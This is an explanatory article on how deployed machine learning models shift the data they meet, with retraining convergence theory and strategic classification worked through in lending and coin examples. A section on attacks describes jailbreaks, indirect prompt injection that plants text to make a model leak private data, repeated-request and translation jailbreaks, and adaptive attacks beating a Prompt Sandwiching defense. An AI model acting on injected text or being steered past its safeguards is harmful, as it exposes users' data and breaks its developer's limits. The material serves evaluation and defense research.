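# How deploying a machine learning model changes the data it meets, and how attackers adapt to its defenses

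## What changes when a model goes into use

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behavior from examples, called training data, instead of from rules that a programmer writes. A bank may collect past loans, each marked repaid or defaulted, and a mail provider may collect messages that users have reported as spam. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its errors on those examples stop shrinking. The developer tests the model on examples kept out of training and, if the error rate is acceptable, deploys it, which means using it on new cases. Developers commonly retrain the model later on more recent data.

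A model's error rate measured before deployment applies to new cases only as far as they resemble the old ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it meets in use, where "distribution" means how often each kind of case occurs. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that the usual mathematical account of learning assumes no model can affect the source of its data. Weather forecasts fit this assumption because predicting rain does not cause it, but forecasts about people often do not. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the activity it described. The effect of a deployed model on the data it later meets is now called performativity.

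### Independent shift and model-caused shift

Some shift would happen whether or not anyone deployed a model. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) gives the example of a medical-imaging model that moves to a hospital with different scanners. Researchers call this kind of shift exogenous, and shift that follows from the model's own deployment endogenous. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give medical examples of both. The aging of a patient population is exogenous, while a triage tool can cause endogenous shift by changing which patients arrive and when.

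The triage tool changes only the mix of cases, not the link between symptoms and illness. A model that predicts hospital readmission can change the link between patients' characteristics and their outcomes. Suppose it flags a patient as high-risk, staff arrange follow-up care, and the patient stays well at home. The patient then appears in the records as someone with those characteristics who was not readmitted. If a developer retrains the model on these records without noting who got the extra care, the new model will rate similar patients as low-risk, and they may be sent home without follow-up care.

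Real shift is usually a mixture, which Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write as

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) · D(θ) + α_t · P_t

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and the distribution map D(θ) gives the data that result from deploying that model. P_t is an outside source of data at time t that does not depend on the model, and α_t, between 0 and 1, is that source's share. At α_t = 0.25, three-quarters of cases come from a population that reacts to the model. The weighted sum is a simplification because it does not let the two parts interact. For example, borrowers may respond to a credit score differently in a recession than in a boom.

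In practice, a developer sees only that accuracy has fallen. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) offers a method that splits the fall among the parts of the data that changed, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Many shifts do no harm, and some raise accuracy. Knowing which part of the data changed doesn't tell the developer whether the model caused the change. To find out, the developer needs a comparison, such as branches or hospitals where nobody used the model.

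### Three channels

Deploying a model changes the data it receives and the ways it fails, because people respond to its decisions, attackers search for inputs that defeat it, and repairs move failures from one place to another.

Suppose a lender's model counts open credit lines against applicants. An applicant who learns this can close two of them before applying, which improves her score without changing her ability to repay. Real credit scores can be manipulated in a similar way. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) lists the number of open bank accounts among the features that people can manipulate in FICO scores, which US lenders use widely. Other applicants may actually become more disciplined with money to improve their scores, and end up safer borrowers. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) models this case, in which the outcome changes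 along with the features.

People's circumstances can also change without any intention on their part. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the founding paper of the field, opens with the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to an applicant with a high predicted risk of default, which itself makes default more likely. Sometimes the deployer wants the prediction to change the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes US school districts that predict which students may not graduate so that schools can help them and prevent the predicted outcome.

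When a filter blocks a spammer's message, the spammer changes the wording, sends it again, and keeps whichever version gets through. Like the loan applicant, the spammer alters an input to get a better decision, so Kehrenberg and colleagues count adversarial attacks as a form of performative prediction. But a spammer can try far more changes than most applicants do, sending thousands of variants to see which get through. The main limit on rewriting is that the message must still work as spam. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about malware, which must still work as malware after it has been changed to pass the detector. An attacker also needs only one input that the model gets wrong, however unusual, whereas a population of applicants shifts the typical case.

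A repair is any change to a deployed system in response to an observed failure, such as retraining, a filter or a rule. If the mail provider blocks every message that names a drug spammers advertise, spam falls, but a pharmacy's genuine mail starts to disappear. More generally, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, that systems optimized to resist attack may lose accuracy and treat groups less fairly.

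Ordinary software offers an analogy, since a repair can miss problems or cause new ones. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of incident reports, describes responders who resolved a partial outage and then found that unnoticed problems in other services had set off a cascade. In another case, a responder trying to speed up data replication deleted about 300 gigabytes, some of it permanently. Neither case involves machine learning, so they show only that the pattern is familiar to engineers.

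### Why a low failure rate before release can mislead

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lender's test suggests 50 of every 1,000 approved applicants will default, a rate of 5%. After release, more applicants learn about the credit lines. Another 100 applicants whom the model would have refused now pass, and 30 of them default. The lender now has 80 defaults among 1,100 loans, or 7.3%, even though the model's parameters haven't changed and the test was accurate for the applicants it covered.

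Random testing almost never finds rare failures. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that fails one time in a billion with a system that never fails. A million random tests of the first system have just under a 0.1% chance of finding at least one failure, so testers would nearly always see no difference between the two. An attacker who can steer the system toward the failure is much more likely to trigger it.

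Even an unskilled attacker can repeat a refused request. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. They also tested repeated requests on Llama 2-7B, a small open model. Their stricter automated judge counted no successes when the model answered each of 50 harmful requests once, but it counted a success for half of them when the model answered each one 100 times, with the wording unchanged. The 50% is a rough figure, because some of the answers were incoherent and picking the best of many gives a judge more chances to err. Even so, a single refusal was poor evidence that the model would go on refusing.

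### Why "fix what we observe and repeat" needs a stable source of failures

Developers usually respond to failures after release by collecting them, repairing the system, and repeating the process. This works when the source of failures is stable, because each round removes part of a fixed stock and the remaining failures become rarer. But deploying a model changes the source. Each new model is trained on data that the previous one helped produce, and its release changes the data again. Perdomo and colleagues note that people often regard retraining as a cat and mouse game, a necessary chase after a moving target.

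The observed failures are also only some of the model's errors. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a lender whose later data include only approved loans. A good borrower whom the model wrongly refused never shows up as an error, so no number of rounds of correction will fix the mistake. Attackers can also study a repair and adapt their next attempt to it.

Repeated repair can still work. Lee and Zrnic prove that, for models whose loss function meets certain conditions, retraining on the latest data keeps up with mild shift, but they find it ineffective when shift is unpredictable. Success also depends on what engineers repair. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) analyzes silent failures in one deployed system built on a language model, and divides nearly every failure into a trigger (such as a malformed byte), an amplifier (the design flaw that spreads the damage) and a concealer (such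 as a status file that reads "ok" despite the failure). Every recurrence in its records followed a fix that dealt only with the trigger. The environment keeps producing new triggers, but the number of amplifiers and concealers is finite. The evidence comes from a single system, and classifying causes afterward leaves room for hindsight bias, but it suggests that a team can eventually finish the repairs if it works on amplifiers and concealers.

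### Terms for attacks and defenses

A threat model describes the attacker a defense is supposed to stop, including the attacker's goals, knowledge, abilities and resources. The attacker's knowledge can range from full access to the model's parameters ("white-box") to seeing only its final outputs ("black-box"). Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, although the defender may keep a small, replaceable secret such as a key. An attack must also stay within the threat model to refute a defense's claim. If a defense is claimed to resist small changes to an image, fooling it with a large change is useful research but does not refute the claim.

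A static test runs a defense against a fixed set of attacks collected beforehand. An adaptive attack is built or tuned against a particular defense after that defense is complete. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that if the defender then changes the defense, a new adaptive attack has to take the change into account. Each change therefore puts the earlier test results out of date. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on Google's Gemini models, explains that adaptive testing matters in practice because an attacker who knows the deployed defense will probably optimize against it.

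Two kinds of attack on language models recur. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce what its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes, for example by sending out private data. Vassilev and colleagues use "prompt injection" more broadly, to include text typed by the user, and call the planted kind indirect. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) use the narrower sense in *The Attacker Moves Second*. One defense they tested against injections, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Static attacks from a benchmark had success rates as low as 1% against it, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

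Attack success rate is the share of attack goals or attempts that succeed. If an attacker makes 100 attempts at each of 50 goals and succeeds once on every goal, the rate is 100% of goals but 1% of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues count goals, while *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) describes the rate as typically a share of attempts. The rate also depends on how success is judged. For attacks that translate a request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, Nguyen and colleagues measured 96.0% when they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase, and 2.7% when a second model scored whether the answer was specific and convincing. On one of the target models, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed had only translated the request back into English. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that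 such differences often undermine comparisons between studies, including claims that one system is safer than another.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on deployed models includes proofs, red teaming, repair experiments, and records from hospitals and mail providers. Red teaming is organized testing in which people try to make a system fail, and long programs repeat the tests as the defenses change. In a repair experiment, researchers fix one failure and then measure others. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of an unwanted behavior, some prompt will trigger it. They conclude that testing can raise the effort an attack requires but cannot guarantee that attacks will fail.

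| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | The conditions under which retraining settles, and how good the resulting model is | Whether real people, attackers and data meet those conditions |
| Experiments on people | That a decision or a known rule changes behavior, and by how much | Behavior over years, with higher stakes, once people have traded tips |
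| Field records | What happened at full scale to real people | What would have happened without the model, unless there is a comparison group; failures that nobody recorded |
| Attack studies | That a defense breaks under a stated threat model | How often real attackers would break it; that an unbroken defense is safe |
| Long red-team programs | How much effort a break takes, and whether that grows as defenders respond | Attacks that the testers did not think of; attackers with other budgets and motives |
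| Repair experiments | Whether fixing one failure makes another, measured one worse or better | Failures outside the measured set; the sum of many repairs over years |

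## Theory of retraining when the model changes its own data

Repeated retraining succeeds if the model eventually stops changing and the final model predicts well. Perdomo and colleagues formalized both conditions. Their framework starts from the distribution map D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Developers usually learn about this map only by deploying models and collecting the resulting data.

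Each data point z consists of a person's features x and an outcome y, such as whether the person repaid a loan. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) scores how badly the model does on z, for example by squaring the gap between its forecast and the outcome. Performative risk is the model's average loss on the data its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E_{z ~ D(θ)} [ℓ(z; θ)]

E is the average over data points drawn from D(θ). The parameters θ appear twice because changing them changes both the forecasts and the data. Ordinary training changes only the forecasts, because it uses existing data.

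A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all available models:

θ_PO = the θ that minimizes E_{z ~ D(θ)} [ℓ(z; θ)]

A performatively stable model is the best one for the data that it produces itself:

θ_PS = the θ that minimizes E_{z ~ D(θ_PS)} [ℓ(z; θ)]

In the formula for θ_PS, the data stay fixed at D(θ_PS) while θ varies. A developer who deploys θ_PS and retrains on the resulting data therefore gets θ_PS back. Another model might have a lower performative risk because it would produce different data, but retraining does not test for this.

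The framework also needs a measure of how strongly the data respond. The distribution map has sensitivity ε if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖

The right-hand side contains the distance between the two models' parameters. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, between the two distributions. If each distribution were a pile of earth, W₁ would be the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. For example, if every applicant's score on one feature rises by 0.3 and nothing else changes, W₁ between the old and new distributions is 0.3. A small ε means that similar models produce similar data.

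### A coin whose odds depend on the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show the difference between stable and optimal models. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and the chance of heads is 1/2 + μX + εθX. The model forecasts this chance as 1/2 + θX. Here μ is the coin's own bias, and ε is how strongly the forecast shifts the chance of heads. Heads could stand for repaying a loan, if a good forecast gets a borrower better terms that make repayment easier.

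With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, ordinary learning on data from before any model was deployed gives θ = 0.2, so the model forecasts a 70% chance of heads when X = 1. Deploying this model raises the actual chance to 72%. Each retraining sets the new θ to μ plus ε times the old θ, which gives 0.22, then 0.222, and approaches the stable model's value, μ/(1 − ε) ≈ 0.2222. The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25.

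| Model | θ | Forecast of heads when X = 1 | Actual chance after deployment | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.2 | 70% | 72% | 0.2020 |
| Stable | 0.2222 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
| Optimal | 0.25 | 75% | 72.5% | 0.2000 |

The stable model's forecast is exactly right, yet the optimal model has a lower average squared error with a forecast that is 2.5 percentage points too high. Average squared error has two parts, the randomness of the coin and the error in the forecast. The optimal model's forecast adds 0.0006 of forecast error, but it also pushes the coin a little further from even odds, which makes the outcome more predictable and cuts the randomness from 0.2006 to 0.1994. If heads stood for default instead of repayment, a lender could lower its performative risk in the same way by pushing borrowers with X = 1 into default, because performative risk measures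 only how far forecasts are from outcomes and ignores what happens to the borrower.

Retraining doesn't preserve the optimal model, either. A developer who deployed θ = 0.25 and kept retraining would get 0.225, then 0.2225, and would converge back to the stable model.

### Why retraining converges when the response is weak

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, under three conditions.

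The loss must be γ-strongly convex, which means that as a function of θ it curves upward like a bowl, at least as sharply as the parabola γθ²/2. It must also be β-jointly smooth, which means that the slope of the loss changes by at most β for each unit of change in either the parameters or the data point. Finally, the sensitivity ε must be smaller than γ/β. After t rounds of retraining the distance to the stable model is then at most

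‖θ_t − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^t · ‖θ_0 − θ_PS‖

The proof compares what happens to two different models when the developer retrains from each of them:

1. Take two models a distance r apart. By the definition of sensitivity, the data they produce differ by at most εr.
2. Joint smoothness limits how much this difference in data can change the slope of the average loss. At any given θ, the slopes on the two sets of data differ by at most βεr.
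3. Retraining on one set of data picks the bottom of a bowl, where the slope is zero. On the other set of data, the slope at that same spot is therefore at most βεr.
4. Strong convexity makes the slope grow by at least γ for each unit of distance from the bottom. The bottom of the other bowl is therefore at most βεr/γ away.

Retraining thus takes two models a distance r apart and returns two models at most (εβ/γ)r apart. When εβ/γ is below 1, the gap shrinks every round. Banach's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about maps that shrink distances, then guarantees that exactly one model stays where it is under retraining and that every other starting point leads to it. (The full proof also covers cases where the best model lies at the edge of the allowed range and the slope there isn't zero.)

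The ratio εβ/γ also determines how long convergence takes. By the theorem's bound, cutting the distance to the stable model a hundredfold takes about 9 rounds when the ratio is 0.5, 46 rounds when it is 0.9, and 460 rounds when it is 0.99. For a lender who retrains once a month, 460 rounds would take 38 years, and the borrowers would change for other reasons in that time.

These results assume that the developer sees the whole distribution each round. When the developer sees only samples, the guarantee from Perdomo and colleagues requires ε below γ/(2β) and a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features.

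### What happens when a condition fails

Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample for each condition. All three use an outcome that depends directly on the deployed parameter.

Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge no matter how weakly the data respond to the model. Suppose the loss is βyθ, which is linear in θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome is y = εθ. Deploying θ = 0.5 makes the outcome positive, so retraining moves θ to −1. The outcome is then negative, so retraining moves θ to 1. The model alternates between 1 and −1 forever, although θ = 0 is stable. A smaller ε makes the outcomes smaller, but the loss is still minimized at one end of the range.

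Smoothness rules out losses whose slope jumps. The counterexample adds a strongly convex term to a heavily weighted loss with a kink. With ε = 0.1, retraining alternates between θ = 2 and θ = −5.

The remaining counterexample has a well-behaved loss, (y − θ)², but the outcome responds too strongly to the model. The outcome is y = 1 + εθ, and β equals γ, so the theorem requires ε below 1. At ε = 0.5, retraining from θ = 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. At ε = 1 it gives 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no stable model exists. At ε = 2 it gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and keeps growing. A perfect model exists at ε = 2, since deploying θ = −1 produces the outcome −1, but retraining from any other starting point moves away from it.

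These examples prove that no condition can simply be dropped from the theorem. Retraining may still work when a condition fails, and a simulation by Perdomo and colleagues suggests that it often works outside the range where the theorem guarantees success.

### A simulated lender

Perdomo and colleagues ran their simulation on 18,357 people from a public credit-scoring dataset on Kaggle, a data science competition site. About 45% of these people had defaulted, and the data included 10 features for each person. Applicants could change three of the features: the share of available credit in use, the number of open credit lines and the number of real estate loans. The lender predicts default with logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability.

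After each deployment, every simulated applicant shifts the three features by −ε times the model's weights on them. This shift best balances a lower predicted risk against a penalty that rises with the square of the change. A larger ε means a smaller penalty for the same change. The shift does not affect whether the applicant defaults.

For the lender's loss, γ is about 0.054 and β is at least 2, so the theorem covers ε only up to about 0.027. Of the values tested, only ε = 0.01 falls within that range. If the model's weight on open credit lines were 0.5, each applicant would shift that feature by 0.005 standard deviations at ε = 0.01, which is almost no response. At ε = 80, another tested value, the shift would be 40 standard deviations, which no real applicant could manage.

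Full retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and diverged when ε was too large. The team also tried taking a single step of gradient descent each round, which moves the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the loss. None of the values of ε met the condition that guarantees convergence for this method, but it still converged for the small ones, though more slowly than full retraining. In a two-feature version that let the team plot every possible model, retraining ended close to the optimum when ε was small and oscillated when ε was large.

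The simulation checks the mathematics, since its applicants follow a formula. They all know the model's weights, respond at once and face the same costs.

### How good the stable model is

Convergence is only useful if the stable model is a reasonable one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model lies close to every optimal one:

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2 · L_z · ε / γ

L_z is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. When deploying the model barely changes the data, or the loss is sharply curved, retraining until the model stops changing produces a model close to the best one available.

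But L_z can be large enough to make the bound meaningless. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows this with an example where the stable model is the worst one. The data point is z = εθ and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2, so the performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)θ². The stable model is θ = 0. If ε is larger than γ/(2β), the coefficient of θ² is negative, so θ = 0 has the highest performative risk of any model. Retraining still converges to it if ε is below γ/β.

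Retraining can make a model steadily worse. Let β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, and let θ range from −10 to 10. (Losses in this example can be negative, and lower is better.) Suppose the developer has deployed θ = 8, so the data point is 6 and the loss is −16. On those data the best model is θ = 6, with a loss of −18. But after the developer deploys θ = 6, the data point falls to 4.5 and the loss rises to −9. The next round gives θ = 4.5 and a loss of about −5. Each retrained model has a lower loss than its predecessor on the existing data but a higher one once deployed, and the loss approaches 0. The best models are at the ends of the range, with a loss of −25. The distance bound is 15 here, but no model in the range is more than 10 away from the stable one, so the bound excludes nothing.

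A developer who wants the optimum therefore has to anticipate the response, not just react to it. Miller and colleagues prove that, under an extra condition on how the data change with the model, the performative risk is bowl-shaped when ε is at most γ/(2β). Standard search methods can then find the lowest point by trying models and measuring their risk. For some simple responses, such as a shift proportional to θ, the risk can be bowl-shaped at any ε.

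### When no stable model exists, or nobody can find it

Some settings have no stable model to converge to. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model is a single forecast θ between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the forecast is above 1/2 and 1 if it is below. Traffic forecasts can work roughly like this, because drivers avoid a road when an app predicts a jam and crowd onto it when the app predicts it will be clear.

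Suppose the developer deploys θ = 0. The outcome is 1, so retraining on the latest data gives θ = 1. The outcome is then 0, and retraining gives θ = 0. The forecasts alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and each has a squared loss of 1, the largest possible. Always forecasting 1/2 would give a loss of only 1/4, but no single forecast is stable. The distribution map jumps at 1/2, so no finite ε bounds its sensitivity. Jumps like this arise when institutions act on a cutoff, as when a school helps only the students whose predicted chance of graduating is below some level.

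Perdomo and colleagues prove that when the response has no jumps, a stable model exists for any finite ε if the loss is convex and continuous and the parameters have a bounded range. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding one is PPAD-complete once εβ/γ exceeds 1, even by a small margin that depends on the accuracy required. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in a class of problems that always have a solution, and no known method solves them quickly in every case. The best-known is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game in which no player gains by changing only their own.

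A stable model resembles a Nash equilibrium, in that the model is the developer's best response to the data and the data are the population's response to the model. An optimal model corresponds to a game in which the developer moves first and anticipates the population's response.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove hardness by showing that finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a fixed point of a function T, meaning an input that T leaves unchanged. They use a squared loss, for which retraining returns exactly the data point that the population produces. The population responds to θ with (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ), so a stable model is a fixed point of T. Because λ can be tiny, the sensitivity of this response can be barely above 1.

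They also prove a limit that doesn't depend on assumptions about which problems are hard. In the worst case, any method that learns only by submitting a model and seeing which model retraining would return needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

This result covers the worst case, and the populations that make the problem hard are artificial. Real applicants or drivers might respond in ways that make a stable model easy to find. Anagnostides and colleagues also give an efficient method that works when εβ/γ is just above 1, where ordinary retraining can fail. The range of values it covers is narrow and shrinks as the required accuracy rises. They leave open whether finding a stable model is hard in the usual form of strategic classification, in which people spend effort or money to change their features, and suspect that it may be easier.

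A developer could try to get εβ/γ below 1 by adding a penalty on large parameters, which raises γ. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that a strong enough penalty can also remove the stable models worth finding.

### Stability by mixing models

The obstacles disappear if the developer may choose at random among several models. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, consider a mixture of T models, from which the system picks one at random for each case. The mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

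Their result relies on algorithms for online learning, where a learner chooses a model each round and then sees that round's loss ℓ_t. The learner's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight:

Regret_T = Σ ℓ_t(θ_t) − min_θ Σ ℓ_t(θ)

A no-regret algorithm's regret per round falls to zero over time, whatever the sequence of losses. Gradient descent with shrinking steps has this property when the losses are convex, and retraining on all the data collected so far has it when they are strongly convex.

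Farina and Perdomo prove that if a developer runs any such algorithm on bounded losses, an equal mixture of the models it produced is stable to within Regret_T/T. This holds for any distribution map, including one with jumps.

The proof starts from the fact that the mixture's average loss equals the average, over the T rounds, of each model's loss on its own data. The no-regret property guarantees that no single model would have done much better on the data points the developer saw. Those points are random draws, so the losses on them may differ from the average losses in the definition. But each draw comes after the algorithm has fixed that round's model, so these differences average out to zero.

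For convex losses, the bound on the gap shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. For strongly convex losses, it shrinks almost in proportion to the number of rounds.

In the threshold example, the mixture does much better than retraining on the latest data. Farina and Perdomo let a forecast of exactly 1/2 lead to the outcome 1. If the developer starts at θ = 0 and then always deploys the average of all past outcomes, the forecasts are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. The outcomes still alternate between 1 and 0. The average loss is about 0.253 after 1,000 rounds and falls towards 1/4. No single forecast would have done better than 1/4 on those outcomes, so the mixture is stable in the limit.

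Yet every forecast in the sequence misses its outcome by at least 1/2. When the forecast rises above 1/2, the outcome is 0, and when it returns to 1/2, the outcome is 1. A stable system can be wrong every time because stability only means that no other fixed model would have done better on the same data. In this example, 1/2 is also the optimal forecast, so nothing better was possible. In other cases, Miller and colleagues showed, a stable solution can be the worst one. Farina and Perdomo list as an open question when stable and optimal models coincide.

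Mixing also has practical drawbacks. Two people with identical features may get different decisions because the lottery gave them different models. The developer also has to deploy many models along the way, each of which affects real people. In a separate paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo aim to limit the number of deployments as well as data and computing time. They describe the usual assumptions limiting a model's influence as "patently false in practice".

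The mixture result also covers several developers whose models affect the same people, such as competing lenders. Earlier guarantees required the squared ratios εβ/γ, one for each developer, to sum to less than 1. If every lender had a ratio of 0.3, that condition would hold for at most eleven lenders. Farina and Perdomo do not need this condition. If every lender runs a no-regret algorithm on its own data, the mixture of their joint choices is stable, in the sense that no lender would gain by switching to one fixed model.

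### Populations with memory

In the basic framework, the data depend only on the model now in use. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let them depend on the past as well. A transition map takes the previous distribution and the new model and gives the next distribution:

d_t = Tr(d_{t−1}; θ_t)

People can respond to a model at different speeds. Brown and colleagues give the example of college admissions, where students from poorer backgrounds may adapt more slowly to a tougher selection process because they depend on free tutoring and counseling that take time to set up. The mix of applicants then keeps changing for years after a college last changed its rules.

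The condition for convergence is stricter when the data also depend on the previous distribution. Brown and colleagues let ε limit the effect of both the previous distribution and the new model, and prove that retraining converges when ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1. With β = γ, this condition requires ε below 1/2, while the basic framework requires only ε below 1.

Their example uses a squared loss and an outcome equal to 1 + ε times the previous outcome + ε times the new model. At ε = 0.4, retraining from θ = 1 gives 1.8, 2.44 and so on towards 5. At ε = 0.6 it gives 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and never settles, because the outcome's first response to a new model is smaller than its full response. If the developer raises θ by 1 and leaves it there, the outcome rises by 0.6 in the first round, but the effect builds over later rounds to 1.5. A developer who measured only the first round's response would wrongly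 conclude that retraining was safe.

One alternative is delayed retraining, in which the developer keeps a model in place until the data stop changing before fitting a new one. Brown and colleagues prove that this method also converges under similar conditions. Their bound on the number of rounds it needs is worse than the bound for retraining every round, but when several groups respond at different speeds, either method can be faster, depending on how many groups there are.

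Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend in any way on the whole history of models, including the mixture of model-caused and independent shift that Lee and Zrnic studied. The guarantee then applies to the sequence of deployed models. On average over the run, no single fixed model would have done much better on the same data.

### Learning from people who have already responded

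Developers often train a model on a sample and then deploy it to a larger population. Performativity can make the sample less representative of that population, because the model's predictions change the people in the sample. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) bounds how far a model's error on the population can exceed its error on the sample. One term of the bound shrinks as the sample grows. Another grows with the share of sampled people whose data changed in response to predictions, and collecting more data doesn't remove this term if that share stays the same.

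In the worst case, people in the sample act in ways that make the predictions come true, while people in the population do the opposite. A navigation company might test its app on drivers in San Francisco who follow its advice, then release it to drivers across the Bay Area who do the reverse. The model would look good in the test because the drivers followed its advice, which would no longer be true after release.

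Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the bound with German employment records. Job centers can use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, and effective training makes the prediction less likely to come true. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had at least one changed feature 14 days later. Under the bound, with 95% probability, the model's logistic loss on the population is at most 0.3 higher than on the sample. Of that 0.3, 0.01 comes from the limited sample and 0.29 from the people whose records changed.

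A forecaster who always predicts 50% has a logistic loss of 0.69, so 0.3 is a large upper bound for a 3% change. But the bound has to hold for nearly any kind of response, so the actual gap could be far smaller. The data also contained no record of any real predictions, and the 1,816 people's records may have changed for reasons unrelated to a model. The exercise therefore illustrates the formula but does not measure performativity.

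Repeated retraining on the same sample can widen the gap further. The part of the bound that comes from people's responses grows exponentially with the number of rounds when the response is strong, and levels off when it is weak. Rodemann and colleagues therefore get their tightest guarantee from the first model, before any retraining. They still find the later data useful because each round shows how many people respond, which helps predict what will happen when the model reaches the whole population.

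### What the theory leaves out

Developers don't know D(θ), so they can't use ε to check whether retraining will converge. Estimating how the data responds takes experiments or records from several deployed models. Even then, ε has to hold for every possible pair of models. Comparing two deployed models can prove that ε is at least a certain size, and so can show that the theorem doesn't apply, but no number of comparisons can rule out a bigger change from an untried model.

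The conditions on the loss are also restrictive, because ordinary squared loss and logistic loss aren't strongly convex for every data point unless the developer adds a penalty term. For those two losses, Farina and Perdomo prove that another no-regret algorithm still gives a stable mixture. Neural network losses generally aren't convex at all, so neither the original convergence theorem nor the gradient-descent guarantee for mixtures covers them.

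The basic framework also assumes that the distribution map is fixed, so deploying the same model at two different times must give the same data. That may be reasonable for applicants who respond predictably to a published rule, but a spammer may fail against a filter in January and get through the same filter in March after thousands of attempts. The transition map of Brown and colleagues lets the past affect the data but keeps the rule of response fixed. Farina and Perdomo drop that requirement too, but their guarantee compares the developer only with a single model used throughout. If spammers change their methods every week, every fixed filter may do badly, and matching the best fixed filter is then a weak guarantee.

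## Theory of people and attackers who choose their response

The distribution map D(θ) describes how a population responds to a model but not why. Strategic classification derives the response from the choices of individuals. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model it as a game between a deployer and the people it classifies:

1. The deployer publishes a classifier f, a rule that answers 1 (accept) or −1 (reject) for any set of features.
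2. Each person, knowing f, may change their features from x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). They choose the x′ that maximizes f(x′) − c(x, x′).
3. The deployer's payoff is the share of people whose final decision f(x′) matches the one their original features deserved.

Moving from rejection to acceptance raises f by 2. A rejected person therefore moves only if some accepted position costs less than 2 to reach, and then moves to the one with the lowest cost. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and the others respond. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school where students from homes with many books do well. If the school bases admission on the number of books, parents can fill an attic with books nobody reads.

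### A lender that raises its bar

Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score of at least 600. There are 100 applicants at each score. Those who start at 600 or above will repay, and the rest will not. Applicants are willing to raise their scores by up to 50 points to get approved, but doing so doesn't change whether they repay.

Everyone from 550 to 599 therefore moves to 600, and the lender approves 5,000 people who will default. If the lender raises the cutoff to 650, applicants from 600 to 649 move up to 650, while those at 599 or below would need at least 51 points and don't try. The lender then makes no mistakes, but good borrowers who start below 650 must raise their scores by up to 50 points to get loans they used to qualify for without any effort.

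*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* calls the average cost that qualified people must pay for acceptance the social burden. In this example, if good borrowers have scores from 600 to 849, the burden rises with the bar:

| Bar | Bad borrowers approved | Good borrowers who must raise their scores | Social burden, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 5,000 | none | 0 |
| 625 | 2,500 | 600 to 624 | 1.3 |
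| 650 | none | 600 to 649 | 5.1 |

The paper proves that this trade-off holds in general when a more promising set of features always takes more effort to reach. Any rule that is more accurate than the one a deployer would choose by ignoring people's responses also imposes a higher burden. The burden can also fall unequally. If one group needs twice as much effort to gain each point, its members will raise their scores by at most 25 points to be approved. At a bar of 650, the lender then refuses this group's good borrowers with scores from 600 to 624, because they would need to gain more than 25 points.

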